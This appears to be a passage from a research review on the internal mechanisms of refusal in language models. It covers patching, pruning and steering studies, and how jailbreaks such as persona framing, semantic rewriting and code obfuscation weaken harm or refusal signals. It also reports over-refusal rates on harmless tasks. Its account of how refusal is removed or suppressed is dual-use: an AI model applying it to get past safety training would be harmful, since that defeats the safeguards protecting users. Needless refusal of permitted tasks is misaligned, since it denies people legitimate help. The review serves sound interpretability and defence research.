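In six small models from the Qwen and Llama families, the effect was close to zero in the middle layers, positive in the late layers and negative in the last one. The late-layer effect came mostly from the MLP blocks, which process each token separately, rather than from the attention heads. Ganguli and Moraffah propose that early layers detect whether the request is harmful, late MLP blocks turn this into a signal, and a few neurons in the last layer use that signal to allow or block the harmful answer.

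This evidence for a gate is weak. Patching individual groups of neurons had no statistically significant effect. That result fits an effect spread over many neurons at least as well as it fits Ganguli and Moraffah's interpretation, that a very small set of neurons is responsible. Their account of the last layer also relies partly on the single pair about the bomb and the book. When they patched late layers in that pair, the most likely next token changed to words such as "shelter", but we can infer little from that about whether the model was refusing.

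A more basic problem is that the method finds whatever makes a harmful request produce different output from a harmless one, which need not be a mechanism of harmful answering. It includes the causes of refusal when the model refuses the harmful request, and differences in topic, such as bombs rather than books, when the model answers both. Several of the models had no chat training, so many of their results may reflect differences in topic. Even if the proposed gate exists, it supports the default view rather than a separate mechanism for producing harmful answers.

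### Why the model answered, or how it could

Orgad and colleagues claim that the weights they found are necessary for harmful answers, not that they are sufficient. Like the model's ability to read English, these weights are present both when it refuses a plain request and when it answers a jailbreak, so by Lipton's test they can't explain why it refused one and answered the other.

The activity that passes through the weights could differ between refused and answered requests. If the weights for harmful answers contributed much more under a jailbreak than under the plain request, that would help explain why the model answered. Orgad and colleagues didn't make this comparison.

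Work on attention heads comes closer. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, studied a jailbreak that makes the harmful answer look like text to be continued. In Llama 2 7B, they found "safety heads", which made the jailbreak less likely to succeed, and "continuation heads", which made it more likely. Strengthening three safety heads cut the jailbreak's success rate on one set of requests from 16% to 4%. They describe a competition between safety training and the general tendency to continue a text, which models acquire in pretraining. They generated only the first 32 tokens of each reply, so the study shows more about how a harmful answer starts than about what follows.

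On this account, something pushes the model to answer, but the push isn't specific to harm. This is close to the default view, except that it treats the default as an active force. It remains unclear how such jailbreaks overcome refusal. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found that models still represented prefilled requests as harmful, but did not establish whether prefilling actively suppressed refusal or the model was simply continuing the text.

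The pruning results give another reason to count the push to answer as a cause. Suppose a model's refusal score is 2 and its answer score is 3, so it answers. If pruning lowers the answer score to 1, the model refuses, even though its refusal score hasn't changed. This could be why Llama began to refuse ordinary questions about financial advice. If so, a weaker push to answer explains those refusals, and a search for their trigger would find nothing new. But pruning may instead have removed weights that were holding refusals back, and the experiments don't show which happened.

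The default view still mostly explains why a model answered rather than refused, provided it treats the push to answer as a cause that can vary. The separate weights matter more for explaining why a model gave a harmful answer rather than a useless one. When Herring and colleagues' Llama models refused far less often, they didn't produce much more harmful content. A missing refusal can't explain why one model replies with working instructions and another with vague or broken text, because neither refused. They differ in whether they were able to produce the harmful content.

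## Whether refusal can be restored as easily as it is removed

If one switch controlled both refusing and answering, reversing the change that turns a refusal into an answer should turn an answer into a refusal. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* by copying activations between matched runs of the same model in both directions. They needed a smaller change to turn a refusal into an answer than to restore the refusal.

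### One question and two instructions

This test is hard to run with ordinary harmful requests because the requests a model refuses usually differ in subject and length from those it answers. Liu and colleagues instead used harmless questions with two options, A and B. In the answering run, they told the model to reply with the correct letter. In the refusing run, they asked the same question but told the model to withhold the answer for safety reasons and write only "REFUSE". The two prompts were equally long, so each token position in one matched a position in the other.

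The main model, Qwen 2.5 7B, followed both instructions every time. It never gave the answer in the refusing run, even though it had worked the answer out by the last token of the prompt, where a simple probe recovered it perfectly from the activations.

Liu and colleagues then used activation patching. They copied activations from the answering run into the refusing run to get the model to answer, and in the opposite direction to restore a refusal. Each copy replaced all the activations at one layer for one or more tokens at the end of the prompt.

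They measured the effect in two ways. The first, which they call the A/B readout, is how often the correct letter scores higher than the wrong one as the next token. For the second, they let the model write a reply. They counted the reply as an answer if it began with the correct letter and as a refusal if it contained wording such as "refuse" or "sorry", so one reply could count as both.

### What one token can change

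Copying the activations for only the last token made the model give the answer in all cases. In the later layers, the readout rose to 1.00 and every reply began with the correct letter. This also held when the model generated ten replies to each question with some randomness in word choice.

The reverse copy left the readout at 0.50. Liu and colleagues use the gap between 1.00 and 0.50 as their main measure of the asymmetry, but this gap is hard to interpret because the refusing run already had a readout of 0.50, the chance level, before any copying. A reverse copy that worked perfectly could therefore also give 0.50.

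The replies are better evidence. At the three layers tested, the reverse copy cut the share of correct answers from 100% to 50%, 34% and 0%, but it never produced a refusal. Liu and colleagues then copied more tokens:

| Tokens copied | Into the refusing run | Into the answering run |
|---|---|---|
| Last one | 100% answers, 50% with refusal wording | 50% answers, no refusals |
| Last two | 50% answers, no refusal wording | 17% answers, 66% refusals |
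| Last three | 100% answers, no refusal wording | No answers, 84% refusals |

The figures for releasing an answer with one token come from later layers than the others, where that copy worked best.

Removing refusal is much easier than restoring it when only one token is copied, but the difference is much smaller with three. Half of the answers released by copying one token also contained refusal wording, so the model hadn't completely stopped refusing. Getting an answer without refusal wording every time took three tokens, the same number it took to restore most refusals.

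The three tokens are fixed markers that open the model's turn and are the same in both prompts, so their importance must come from information the model has gathered there from earlier in the prompt. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) also found, in six Qwen models, that the start of the answer matters. When these models reasoned before answering, their MLP blocks contributed little to refusal during the reasoning and much more where the answer began.

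### Why a refusal might be easier to break

*How to use and interpret activation patching* warns that the two directions of copying are not mirror images, even in a very simple circuit. Suppose a model refuses only if a signal is present at all three of the last positions:

| | Signals present | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing run | 3 | Refuses |
| Refusing run, one signal replaced | 2 | Answers |
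| Answering run | 0 | Answers |
| Answering run, one signal added | 1 | Answers |
| Answering run, three signals added | 3 | Refuses |

The refusal depends on three signals. Changing one is enough to remove it, but restoring it takes changes to all three. This asymmetry doesn't require a separate mechanism for answering, because the same signals control both outcomes. A single missing signal can explain why the model answered, while an explanation of why it refused has to include all three.

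Copying more tokens into the answering run doesn't always restore more refusals. When Liu and colleagues copied a fourth token, at the layer where three had worked best, the model went back to answering every question. They suggest that the positions interfere with one another but don't have an explanation.

They also looked for a smaller part of the model that would have the same effect. Copying the output of any single attention head, or of only the attention heads or only the MLP blocks, changed nothing in either direction. This result is weaker than it may seem, because the full activations at a layer include what all the earlier layers have added, while a head's output includes only what that head adds.

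### The wrong letter as a control

Liu and colleagues tested whether any instruction that overrides the normal answer is easier to remove than to restore. They replaced the instruction to refuse with an instruction to give the wrong letter. Copying one token now worked in both directions. Qwen gave the correct letter every time after one copy and the wrong letter every time after the reverse copy. Llama 3.1 8B gave the correct letter 83% of the time and the wrong letter 100% of the time.

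In another version, the model had to reply with a sentence beginning with A or B. The first letter again switched every time in both directions. The model produced the exact sentence in every case when the researchers restored the wrong answer, but in only 17% of cases when they released the correct one, which is the reverse of the earlier asymmetry.

The main result is informative because these controls show that copying one token can restore an instructed reply. But a wrong letter differs from the right letter much less than a refusal does. Both prompts call for a letter, so the rest of the answering prompt supports the wrong letter almost as well as the right one, while nothing in it supports a refusal.

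A closer comparison would use a word that is neither a letter nor a refusal. Liu and colleagues told Qwen to write "PASS", "NONE" or "SKIP", and copying one token produced the correct answer every time. However, they don't report trying the reverse, which would be to restore the word. If "PASS" were as hard to restore as a refusal, the asymmetry would come from departing from the requested format and would have little to do with refusing.

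The format may also matter because a strict instruction about the form of the reply can suppress refusal. Epifantsev and colleagues separated the parts of a multiple-choice prompt and found that such an instruction caused most of the drop in refusal. In Llama 3.1 8B, on questions it usually refused in open form, the instruction cut the probability of a refusal opener from about 50% to 5%. The answering prompt used by Liu and colleagues also restricts the form of the reply, so their reverse copy had to overcome an instruction that may work against refusal. The wrong-letter control did not, because a wrong letter obeys the instruction.

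### Stopping an answer and composing a refusal

At the last of the three layers tested, copying one token from the refusing run stopped every correct answer but produced no refusals. Liu and colleagues therefore distinguish suppressing an answer from composing a refusal. An answer is suppressed when any other token beats the correct letter, but to compose a refusal the model has to choose a suitable opening and then continue it. In Kazei's experiments, most replies that steering had opened like a refusal still went on to give an answer.

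The form of a refusal can also change separately from whether the model refuses. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, removing part of the refusal direction from a late layer of Gemma 2 9B changed some replies from first-person refusals, such as "I cannot provide instructions", to warnings that the request or substance was dangerous.

Liu and colleagues tested the distinction further by steering. They averaged the difference between the refusing and answering runs over 256 pairs, then added it to the answering run at different strengths. A strength of 1 moves the average answering activations exactly to the average refusing activations. In a middle layer of Qwen 2.5 7B, a strength of 0.5 stopped all the answers, but the rate of explicit refusals reached 84% only at a strength of 2.

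Simple geometry would not lead us to expect this, because the pairs differed in much the same way, with 84% to 89% of the squared difference lying along the shared direction. But the strongest steering produced as many refusals as copying the actual activations for three tokens. Steering with the average difference can therefore restore refusals in this model, though only when researchers push the activations well beyond their usual range.

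Other researchers, including Arditi and colleagues, Joad and colleagues, and Son and colleagues, caused refusals more easily by adding a direction. Son and colleagues' steering had its largest effect in Llama models. One likely reason for the difference is that Joad and colleagues kept adding the direction while the model wrote its reply, whereas Liu and colleagues changed only a few tokens before the reply began. Continued steering can make each new word of the refusal more likely.

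A signal added at one layer may also fade before it can affect the reply. In the multilingual model studied in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), an added harm signal faded within about two layers and was gone by the output.

### Other models and more natural requests

Liu and colleagues repeated the main tests on six more models. The table shows the best result from copying one token and the result of adding the average difference.

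| Model | Answers released | Refusals restored | Adding the average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 0% | Refusals, mainly at high strength |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 17% | Refusals at one layer |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 0% | Refusals at one layer |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 100% | 0% | No explicit refusals |
| Gemma 4 26B | 100% | 0% | No explicit refusals |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0% | 0% | No effect |
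| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0% | 0% | No effect |

The results from the first five models support the claim that it is easier to remove a refusal by copying one token than to restore one. The two larger Qwen models' replies don't show this difference, because copying one token neither removed refusals nor restored them. Removing the average direction also had no effect on these two models, though it stopped refusals in the other five.

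Liu and colleagues still found an asymmetry in the larger models' A/B readout. At one layer of the 14B model, copying a token from the answering run raised the readout from 0.66 to 1.00. The correct letter now always scored higher than the wrong one, but the model still refused, so something else must have scored higher than both. Researchers who rely on the readout could therefore think they have released an answer when the user would see no change.

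The choice of layers may explain some of these null results. Liu and colleagues first tested layers 16, 22 and 26 in all three Qwen models. These run from the middle to near the end of the 7B model, which has 28 layers, but all three are in the first half of the 32B model, which has 64. When they measured the readout at four deeper layers of the 32B model, copying one token raised it to 1.00 at all four. The average direction may have more effect on large models than their results suggest, because they didn't try it at those deeper layers.

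*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found the same difficulty in another large model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Removing an average refusal direction turned only 4% of refusals into coherent answers. A second direction stopped 88% of refusals, but only by making the text incoherent. Refusal isn't always easy to remove, and a model in which it is hard both to remove and to restore provides little evidence that removal is easier.

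Liu and colleagues also tested Qwen 2.5 7B on free-form requests for speeches, threads and blog posts. They kept the 66 of 108 pairs in which the model reliably refused one request and answered the other. Copying from the answered request into the refused one produced a usable answer in 59% to 64% of cases, depending on the layer. Copying in the other direction restored refusal in 45% of cases at the earliest layer tested, 2% at the next and none at the last.

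A larger set of 283 pairs gave similar results, but 253 of them were requests for speeches. The researchers had dropped requests for emails and articles because the model did not refuse them consistently. These tests show that the asymmetry can occur outside the A/B task, but not how often it occurs with ordinary harmful requests.

The steep drop between layers may help explain why refusals are hard to restore. When the model writes a new token, it can use copied activations only in the layers above the copy. A copy made in a late layer can change the first word, but the model then has few layers in which to pick up the refusal for later words. An answer may depend less on the copied activations, because a model that has begun to comply tends to continue.

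### Locality by token and locality by layer

These results seem to conflict with the pruning experiments in the previous section, which found that refusal was concentrated in a narrow part of the model while harmful answering was spread out. In these results, one token is enough to get the model to answer, but restoring a refusal takes several.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026), another version of that pruning study, looked for the shortest run of consecutive layers in which pruning had as much effect as pruning the whole model. For refusal, five to seven layers were enough, or 11% to 16% of each model's layers. For harmful answers, pruning had to cover half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Pruning the quarter where it had the most effect lowered the harmfulness score only from 0.67 to 0.61, while pruning the whole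 model lowered it to 0.35. In the two Qwen models, even half the layers were not enough.

The studies measure different kinds of locality. Orgad and colleagues looked for refusal in a narrow band of layers, and Liu and colleagues looked for it in a small number of tokens. Every token passes through the same weights at a given layer, so a few layers can add refusal signals at several tokens, making refusal local by layer but spread out by token.

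Answering also means something different in the two studies. Liu and colleagues got the model to give a one-letter answer it had already computed. Orgad and colleagues impaired the model's ability to write long harmful replies, which requires much more of the model. Getting a model to give an answer may be easy even if computing that answer takes many layers.

Copying and pruning can also disagree about the same component. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) analyses a simple case in which a component with output *a* affects the result with strength *β*:

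- Effect of copying: *β* × (*a* in the other run − *a* in this run)
- Effect of removal: −*β* × (*a* in this run)

If *β* is 1 and the component's output is 10 in both runs, copying that output from one run to the other changes nothing, but removing it lowers the result by 10. Copying only tests the effect of differences between the two runs, so it can miss a component whose removal would change the result.

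The layers in the two studies do match in the larger Qwen models, which both teams tested. In the 14B model, copying one token raised the readout only at a layer inside the band where Orgad and colleagues located refusal, and failed at two layers before that band. In the 32B model, copying failed at every layer tested before the band and worked at every layer tested within or after it. This suggests that a copy made too early fails because later layers can still read the instruction to refuse from the rest of the prompt. The evidence covers only a few layers in two models, and one study used instructed refusals while the other used harmful requests.

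### Whether post-training causes the asymmetry

Liu and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry comes from training after pretraining. Because preference training and similar methods score whole replies, they might teach a model a way of refusing that is spread across many positions, while leaving its representation of the answer largely intact. Liu and colleagues did not test this, which they say would require comparing two versions of one model, one trained only on example replies and the other also trained by reinforcement learning.

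There is good evidence that the training method affects how a model refuses. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three versions of each of three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B). One version learned to imitate good replies, another learned from replies that included reasoning about whether the request was safe, and the third learned to favour good replies over bad ones through a preference method called ORPO.

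In all three models, each method produced a different refusal direction. The directions from imitation and preference training were more similar to each other than to the one from training with reasoning. In Llama, the method also changed which components had the largest effect. After imitation training, it was an attention head that worked against refusal. After training with reasoning, it was an MLP block that promoted refusal. After preference training, the effect was spread over several MLP blocks. Qwen relied mainly on MLP blocks with every method, so the components involved also depend on the original model.

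On a test of plain harmful requests and jailbreaks, Llama gave unsafe replies 34% of the time after imitation training, 7% after training with reasoning and 1% after preference training. On a set of harmless requests that sounded harmful, it refused 60%, 43% and 34% respectively.

The best layers for restoring refusals also depended on the training. Nguyen and colleagues steered Gemma towards refusing jailbreaks, using the same strength in each of two groups of layers. In the version trained with reasoning, steering the layers where the refusal direction was strongest cut successful jailbreaks by 19 percentage points. Steering the layers that had the greatest effect in patching tests, which were mostly later ones, cut them by only 6 points. In the imitation version, the reductions were 8 and 5 points. This fits the finding that refusals are harder to restore in late layers, and suggests that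 an intervention's success depends on how a model learned to refuse.

The study doesn't show that post-training causes the asymmetry, because Nguyen and colleagues did not compare releasing an answer with restoring a refusal. They also left out reinforcement learning that uses the model's own new replies, the kind of training most relevant to the hypothesis. The preference version needed pairs of good and bad replies, so its training data differed somewhat from the others'. When they ran the same Gemma model twice under matched conditions, 18 of 256 harmless requests changed from refused to answered, so small differences between versions may be noise.

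The models tested by Liu and colleagues refused because the prompt told them to write "REFUSE". This task requires following instructions but may not involve safety training, so a model trained only on ordinary instructions might show the same asymmetry. Repeating the experiment on the published training stages of OLMo 3, which Orgad and colleagues used for pruning, could show whether the asymmetry is already there after instruction tuning or appears only with preference training.

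## Whether the model recognised the harm

Liu and colleagues used harmless questions, so their models had no harm to detect before refusing. When a user asks for something harmful, the model presumably has to register the harm, form a signal to refuse, and then put the refusal into words. If any of these steps fails, the model may answer, so there are three possible explanations of harmful compliance:

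| Explanation | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Missed harm: the model did not register the harm | Absent | Absent |
| Missing link: it registered the harm, but no refusal signal formed | Present | Absent |
| Blocked refusal: a refusal signal formed but did not reach the reply | Present | Present |

How a developer would fix a failure to refuse depends on whether the model recognised the harm. A model that missed the harm has to learn to detect it. If the model recognised the harm but did not link it to refusing, a separate detector could use the information the model already has.

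In the studies below, a model "recognises" harm in a request if its activations resemble those for other harmful requests. This doesn't mean it understands why the request is harmful.

### Harm at one token, refusal at another

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the fixed markers that close the user's turn. The model has read the entire request by the end of the instruction, so any difference between the two tokens comes from further processing. They chose these tokens because models refused far fewer harmful requests when the markers were missing, which suggests that refusal partly forms at the markers.

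They used plain requests, without jailbreaks, and chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families. They located two clusters of activations, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which cluster the model's errors were closer to, where an error was a harmful request that it answered or a harmless request that it refused. Joad and colleagues had excluded such errors, but the errors are useful here because each one matches one cluster in the request's harmfulness and the other in the model's behaviour.

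| The model's error | At the end of the instruction | At the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| It answered a harmful request | Closer to harmful requests it refused | Closer to harmless requests it answered |
| It refused a harmless request | Closer to harmless requests it answered | Closer to harmful requests it refused |

Activations therefore group by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and by behaviour at the end of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues also tested neighbouring tokens, but only activations at the last token of the instruction grouped both kinds of error by harmfulness in every model.

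Harmless requests that a model refuses often sound harmful, so a signal that only detected alarming words would probably have put them in the harmful cluster. The grouping at the end of the prompt is harder to interpret. The researchers point out in a forum summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that activations there could still represent harmfulness, if the model had misjudged the requests it handled wrongly. An answered harmful request would then be grouped with the harmless ones because the model had come to treat it as harmless. To rule this out, they had to change the activations and see what the model did.

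### A question that reverses the usual replies

Zhao and colleagues calculated a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt. The two were nearly at right angles in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. But adding either one to a harmless request made the model refuse, so counting refusals could not show that the two directions represent different things.

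The reply-inversion test separates them by asking a question to which "yes" means harmful:

1. The prompt describes what a user wants to do, such as make a cake.
2. It asks whether the request could cause harm, and tells the model to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.
3. The researchers steer the model along one of the two directions and check whether the reply changes.

Normally a model responds to a harmful request with negative words and to a harmless one with agreeable words. This question reverses that. Zhao and colleagues give two examples:

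| Request | Reply without steering | Reply after changing the harmfulness direction | Reply after adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | "Certainly", after adding it | "No" |
| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No", after subtracting it | "No" |

The cake example is good evidence that the harmfulness direction represents more than refusal. If the direction only produced refusals, adding it should not have made the model say "Certainly".

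Zhao and colleagues also conclude that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgement of harm, because the reply about the cake stayed at "No". This conclusion is less certain. In the bomb example, adding the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No", so it seems to make negative words more likely. That effect could have kept the cake reply at "No" even if the model's judgement had changed.

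Another objection came from a reader of the forum summary, who pointed out that the researchers had plotted the share of "No" replies as a refusal rate, even though a model that says "No" has answered the question. The reader suggested that this might undermine the claim that the direction controls refusal.

The researchers replied that the name "refusal direction" describes the direction's effect, which is to make the model produce words with a refusing meaning. The context determines which words. They accepted that this may be shallower than a true refusal, and said it would be worth asking whether models represent the idea of declining at all. They also expected that if the prompt did not specify the two possible replies, the model would sometimes decline and sometimes say something like "No".

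Their answer fits Kazei's finding that steering often made a reply open like a refusal and then answer the request. It also implies that "a refusal signal formed" may sometimes mean only that negative words became more likely.

### A detector for harm the model did not act on

If a model registers harm but answers anyway, a detector that reads its activations should catch requests the model failed to refuse. Zhao and colleagues built such a detector, Latent Guard, which classifies a request by the cluster its activations are closer to. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to identify unsafe content.

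Zhao and colleagues' detector, Latent Guard, was 75% accurate on persuasion jailbreaks that had worked on Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. The two detectors were closer in accuracy on other kinds of jailbreak. Zhao and colleagues report that Latent Guard was also particularly good at identifying harmless requests that a model had wrongly refused.

In 75% of these successful persuasion jailbreaks, the model's activations still marked the request as harmful, which suggests that a failure to recognise harm cannot explain most of them. It may explain some of the remaining quarter.

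The models' internal signal for harm also remained largely unchanged after Zhao and colleagues retrained them to accept harmful requests. A model retrained in this way would still have the information it needed to refuse, but would answer because the signal no longer led to a refusal or because the refusal was blocked.

### How jailbreaks weaken the harm signal

Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreaks generally reduced the refusal signal, while the harm signal stayed strong for some types. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) put more weight on models failing to recognise harm. They collected 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful prompts, and focused on four models that jailbreaks often worked on: two versions of Vicuna, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B.

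To find a harmfulness direction, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful question as a harmless one while keeping most of its words. They then measured how closely the activations at the end of the instruction matched this direction. In most models, successful jailbreaks lowered the match compared with the same requests asked plainly. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B.

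However, jailbreaks that lowered the harm signal more did not necessarily succeed more often. A poetry-based jailbreak type lowered the signal more than almost any other, but it worked only about 30% of the time on Qwen. A persona-based type lowered Qwen's harm signal less but worked about 96% of the time.

Ball and colleagues also used steering to test how much the harm signal matters. For each type of jailbreak, they averaged the difference in activations between the jailbreak and plain versions of the same requests. They then subtracted this jailbreak vector from the model's activations while it processed other jailbreaks that had worked, including some of different types. In a second test, they removed the harmfulness direction from the vector before subtracting it. The table shows how many of the jailbreaks still worked, averaged over the vectors.

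| Model | After subtracting the jailbreak vector | With the harm part removed from the vector | With a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2% | 48% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2% | 40% | 57% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 30% | 61% |
| MPT 7B | 5% | 7% | 71% |

A vector from one type of jailbreak usually stopped other types too, so they probably share some mechanism. In Vicuna and Qwen, the vector worked much less well when its harm part was removed. This is better evidence that the models missed the harm than the weaker harm signal alone, because it comes from an intervention. But even without the harm part, the vector stopped more jailbreaks than a random vector, and in MPT removing that part made hardly any difference. Ball and colleagues conclude that reducing the harm signal is a central mechanism in most of the models but not the only one. They also warn that one direction may not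 capture everything a model represents about harm, so some of the remaining effect could involve harm too.

These results are compatible with a detector that still finds harm in many jailbreaks, because a jailbreak can weaken the harm signal without removing it. Suppose a plain request has a harm signal of 0.8, the model needs at least 0.6 to refuse, and a detector classifies anything above 0.3 as harmful. If a jailbreak lowers the signal to 0.5, the model answers, but the detector still flags the request. In this example, the drop in the signal explains why the model refused the plain request but answered the jailbreak, even though it registered some harm in both.

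The difference between missed harm and a missing link is therefore partly one of degree. If the signal is too weak to trigger a refusal, a developer could strengthen it or lower the threshold for refusing. Lowering the threshold would probably also make the model refuse more harmless requests.

### Harm the model registers while writing

A model could also miss the harm in a request and recognise it only once its own reply contains harmful content. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for harm and refusal signals at the end of the prompt and in the first 32 tokens of the reply. It tested three types of successful jailbreak: persona framing, which asks the model to play a character; semantic rewriting, which disguises the request by rewording it; and code obfuscation, which hides it in a programming task. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

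| Type of jailbreak | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona framing | Strong | Suppressed | Both strong |
| Semantic rewriting | Suppressed | Present | Both strong |
| Code obfuscation | Weak | Weak | Both weaker |

Persona framing fits the missing-link explanation, and code obfuscation fits the missed-harm explanation. Semantic rewriting fits neither, because the model answered even though a refusal signal was present and a harm signal was not. Chua and colleagues say all three types succeed by suppressing at least one signal before the reply begins, but this doesn't explain why the model answered despite the refusal signal under semantic rewriting.

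One possible reason is that the refusal signal measures more than refusal. Chua and colleagues calculated it by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones, and Joad and colleagues found that such comparisons also capture differences in the prompts' subject matter.

The pattern was less clear in Qwen 2.5 7B. At one late layer, persona framing and semantic rewriting both produced moderate to strong signals for harm and refusal. But Chua and colleagues also report that semantic rewriting made the harm signal negative across most layers in both models. The same type of jailbreak may therefore work differently in different models, and a result can depend on how researchers measure it. Code obfuscation gave more consistent results, and its prompts looked much like harmless ones in both models.

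Chua and colleagues looked for a signal of harm during the reply by comparing the model's activations for harmful and harmless replies. A strong signal shows that the model represents a difference between them, but not that this information could have triggered a refusal. The model may need to represent the difference just to continue the text. Chua and colleagues argue that the signal comes too late, after the model has committed to answering. That is plausible, but measuring the signal doesn't test whether its timing explains why the model didn't refuse.

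### Training the model to use the signal

Chua and colleagues then trained models to produce both signals for harmful requests. For each harmful prompt, part of the training penalty was:

*L* = max(0, *m* − *p*<sub>harm</sub>) + max(0, *m* − *p*<sub>refusal</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>harm</sub> and *p*<sub>refusal</sub> measure how closely the activations match the harm and refusal directions, and *m* is the lowest match that avoids a penalty. Suppose *m* is 0.5 and a prompt has a harm match of 0.6 and a refusal match of 0.1. The harm part of the penalty is zero and the refusal part is 0.4, so training increases the refusal match. For harmless prompts, a different penalty discourages matching either direction. Similar penalties apply during the reply.

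The table shows how often jailbreaks succeeded before and after this training. It also includes ordinary refusal training on the same examples.

| Model and jailbreaks | Original model | Ordinary refusal training | Training on both signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, average of four types | 43% | 16% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code obfuscation | 35% | 46% | 29% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, average of four types | 63% | 26% | 13% |
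| Qwen 2.5 7B, code obfuscation | 42% | 51% | 34% |

The training worked least well on code obfuscation, as we would expect if the model had little harm signal to connect to refusal. Chua and colleagues give the same explanation. The results support distinguishing jailbreaks that leave a usable harm signal from those that mostly hide the harm.

Training on the prompt alone, or on the reply alone, reduced jailbreak success about as much as training on both, so the results don't show that the signal during the reply was essential. The full method also included an ordinary refusal objective and a penalty for changing replies to harmless requests, so the two signals may not account for all of its advantage over ordinary training.

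### A refusal that does not reach the reply

Blocked refusal is the hardest explanation to establish, because researchers have to show that a refusal signal formed and that something later stopped it. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) present evidence of this in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They found a direction for a "compliant persona" and added it at a late layer of each model while the models read 313 harmful requests. They then removed the direction at the same layer or a few layers later.

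| Intervention | Llama refused | Qwen refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 69% |
| Persona direction added | 2% | 32% |
| Added, then removed at the same layer | 97% | 67% |
| Added, then removed two layers later | 86% | 76% |
| Added, then removed four layers later | 50% | 38% |
| Added, then a random direction removed two layers later | 2% | 32% |

Removing the direction at the same layer mostly undoes the addition, so removing it two layers later is more informative. The later removal restored most of Llama's refusals, which means the information needed to refuse was still there after the persona had begun to affect the model. Removing a random direction had almost no effect.

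Zhong and Li conclude that the persona prevents the model from expressing a refusal it has already computed. Their results show that a change in the later layers can do this. But because they made the change only there, the earlier layers processed the request normally, and the persona could not have prevented a refusal signal from forming in them. A persona described in the prompt is present from the first layer and may work differently. In Llama, for example, Chua and colleagues found that persona framing suppressed the refusal signal by the end of the prompt.

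The direction may also represent less about identity than its name suggests. Zhong and Li found it by comparing instructions to give full, direct answers with instructions to withhold information or refuse, so it may partly represent the difference between complying and refusing. In Llama, it has a cosine similarity of −0.18 with the refusal direction. Zhong and Li argue that this is too far from −1 for the two to cancel directly, but adding a large enough vector along the direction could still reduce the refusal signal. For example, a vector of length 20 would lower the projection onto the refusal direction by 3.6.

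They also tried adding the refusal direction back. When they added it after the persona, at one or two late layers, Llama refused 43% or 66% of the requests. When they added it earlier, Llama refused only 3%, and the scoring method counted 96% of its replies as harmful. But a separate judge gave those replies an average score of 0.01 for harmful information, on a scale from 0 to 3, so the early addition probably did not make the model more useful to someone seeking such information.

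With the persona alone, only 42% of Llama's replies counted as harmful, while 56% were neither harmful nor refusals. Zhong and Li call this second group degenerate, meaning typically incoherent or off-topic. But some may have been safe replies without a stock refusal phrase, since 26% of Qwen's replies fell into this category even before steering. As in the pruning experiments, stopping a refusal did not reliably produce a harmful answer.

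The evidence for blocked refusals therefore comes mainly from an artificial intervention. The refusal signal in Llama under semantic rewriting might be a natural example, but only if the signal represents refusal.

The explanation researchers reach also depends on which layers they measure. If a refusal signal forms in a middle layer and fades by a late one, a researcher who measures only the late layer would report a missing link, while one who measures both would report a blocked refusal. Most of these results are averages over many requests, and individual requests may fail for different reasons. Kumar and Ahuja's search for the smallest change that restores a refusal could help separate the explanations in a particular case.

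### Refusing without recognising harm

A model can register harm without refusing, and in over-refusal it refuses without registering harm. Zhao and colleagues found both in plain requests. At the end of the instruction, the models' internal representations of the harmless requests they refused were more like those of other harmless requests than those of harmful ones.

The two errors still need different explanations. If the model complies despite a harm signal, it is enough to say that the signal failed to trigger a refusal. But if the model refuses without a harm signal, something else must have caused the refusal, unless the model refuses by default.

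A mistaken harm signal can also cause over-refusal. Claude 3.5 Haiku declined the harmless request about detecting a bomb, and Chen and Lindsey traced the refusal to features for harmful requests. The model seems to have treated the request as harmful, which is a different kind of error from the ones Zhao and colleagues describe.

### Refusals that depend on the task

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) studies harmless tasks that involve sensitive text. For example, a user might ask a model to classify the sentiment of a question about killing someone. The model can do this without answering the question.

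Their results for Llama 3.1 8B suggest that refusal depends on the task as well as the text. The model refused 37% of harmless requests for translation, 28% for sentiment analysis and 24% for keywords. It refused less than 2% of requests to label parts of speech or shuffle words. The translation and sentiment figures each come from fewer than 50 requests.

Maskey and colleagues calculated separate directions for refusals of harmful requests and over-refusals in each task. They then measured how much of each set of directions a single best direction could capture:

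| Model | Refusals of harmful requests | Over-refusals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.7% | 46.9% | 32.8 points |
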